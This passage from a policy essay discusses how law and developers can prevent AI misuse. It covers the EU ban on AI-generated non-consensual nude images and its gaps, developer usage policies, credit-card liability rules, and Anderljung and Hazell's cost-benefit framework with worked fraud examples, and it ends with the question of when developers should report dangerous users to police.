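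However, it sets no permitted failure rate. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such images, while the introductory text also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A tool that failed once in 10,000 attempts could produce a hundred images from a million attempts, and a court would have to decide whether that was reliable. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

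The ban also leaves gaps. The Grok images that provoked it included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. That picture would probably be legal under the new rule, which covers only images that reveal intimate parts or depict sexually explicit activity. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that national criminal law still largely governs private individuals who make images for personal use. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. One day is too short to judge a law, but websites built to make such images should be the easiest cases.

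Developers' own policies often sound stricter. OpenAI told CBS News that it has "a zero-tolerance policy for using our tools to assist in committing violence". This policy is a rule for users, and it doesn't specify how many violations the safeguards may miss or when the company must call the police. Enforcement reports don't provide this information either. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million banned accounts in half a year covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how much misuse went undetected.

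Some protection comes from outside the model, as when the law gives companies a direct financial reason to prevent harm. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards, where a cardholder can challenge unauthorised charges above $50. This leaves financial companies with much of the cost of fraud, so they invest in security. The rule doesn't require any particular check, and it applies whether or not the thief used AI.

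| Measure | What it requires | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban | No tools made for such images, and adequate safeguards on general tools | Before anyone makes an image |
| Developers' usage policies | Users must not seek harmful help | When the developer refuses, or finds the misuse and bans the account |
| EU duties on online platforms | Remove illegal images once aware of them | After someone has shared an image |
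| American card rule | Let cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50 | When a bank blocks a payment or covers the loss |

The card rule doesn't help much with the largest losses, which come from investment scams, because the victims usually authorise the payments themselves. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment scams in 2025 and $282 million from card and cheque fraud. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because people tend to report card fraud to their bank instead of the FBI. More than half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover once the victim has sent it. A bank can still delay a customer's first large transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange and ask what it is for.

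### Where prevention costs least

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" with three stages. Someone gets the ability to cause harm, then uses it and harms people, and then others respond by punishing the offender or compensating victims. Society can intervene at any stage. For a fake sexual image, a developer can block the request, a platform can stop the image from spreading, and a court can punish the person who made it.

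Later measures usually interfere less with honest users, because by then there is more evidence of what someone is doing. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell therefore advise developers and governments to prefer later measures where possible. They consider restrictions on the model most justified when the harm is especially large, later measures don't work well enough, or the restriction barely affects honest use.

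Their 2023 paper also offers a way to compare measures. Written out in full, its equation is

harm prevented / value lost = (misuses / uses) × (harm per misuse / value per use) × (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse / effect on a caught use)

A result above 1 means the measure prevents more harm than it causes. The paper's verbal definition of how well a measure is targeted inverts the ratio, but the equation gives it correctly.

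Suppose people ask a model for 10 million emails, of which 1,000 are for scams. Each scam email causes an average loss of $50, and each honest one is worth $1 to its writer. A filter that blocks 90% of the scam emails and 5% of the honest ones would prevent $45,000 in losses but cost honest users about $500,000. It would have to block fewer than about one honest email in 220 to save more money than it costs.

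Suppose the developer only records suspicious requests and investigates accounts that make many of them. This prevents 30% of the harm from the scam emails it catches and costs each honest user one cent in lost privacy. The ratio rises to 2.7, although the measure stops far fewer scams. For fraud, the cheapest prevention is therefore probably watching for repeated misuse, together with checks by banks and email providers. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filters.

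The result is very different for a tool that undresses people in photographs. Hardly anyone has a good reason to do this to an identifiable person without consent, so a filter that blocked every such request would block few legitimate ones. Measures taken after an image has spread work badly, because nobody can recall an image that thousands of people have saved. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing such content after the harm is far from enough, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, described it as "stopping it at source" in TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. This is a good argument for intervening early, but the source includes the app stores and search engines that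 lead people to these tools. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing about these tools.

For violent attacks, a developer can refuse tactical advice without refusing to discuss violence, which novelists and historians need to do. But its easiest chance to prevent an attack may come when its staff read something alarming. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 disturbing accounts a year and can narrow them to 100 that seem dangerous, one of which belongs to someone who will attack. If the developer reports all 100, police will question 99 people who would never have hurt anyone. Most people would probably accept that serious intrusion to prevent a school shooting. If the reviewers can't narrow the list, police would have to investigate all 10,000 people and could easily miss the attacker.

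The developer may also have a financial reason not to report users. Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* says the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that OpenAI feared reporting users would expose it to liability. No court has established this, but the incentive is plausible, because a company that reports one dangerous user may have to explain why it missed another. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting companies that report in good faith and holding companies responsible for serious warnings they ignore.
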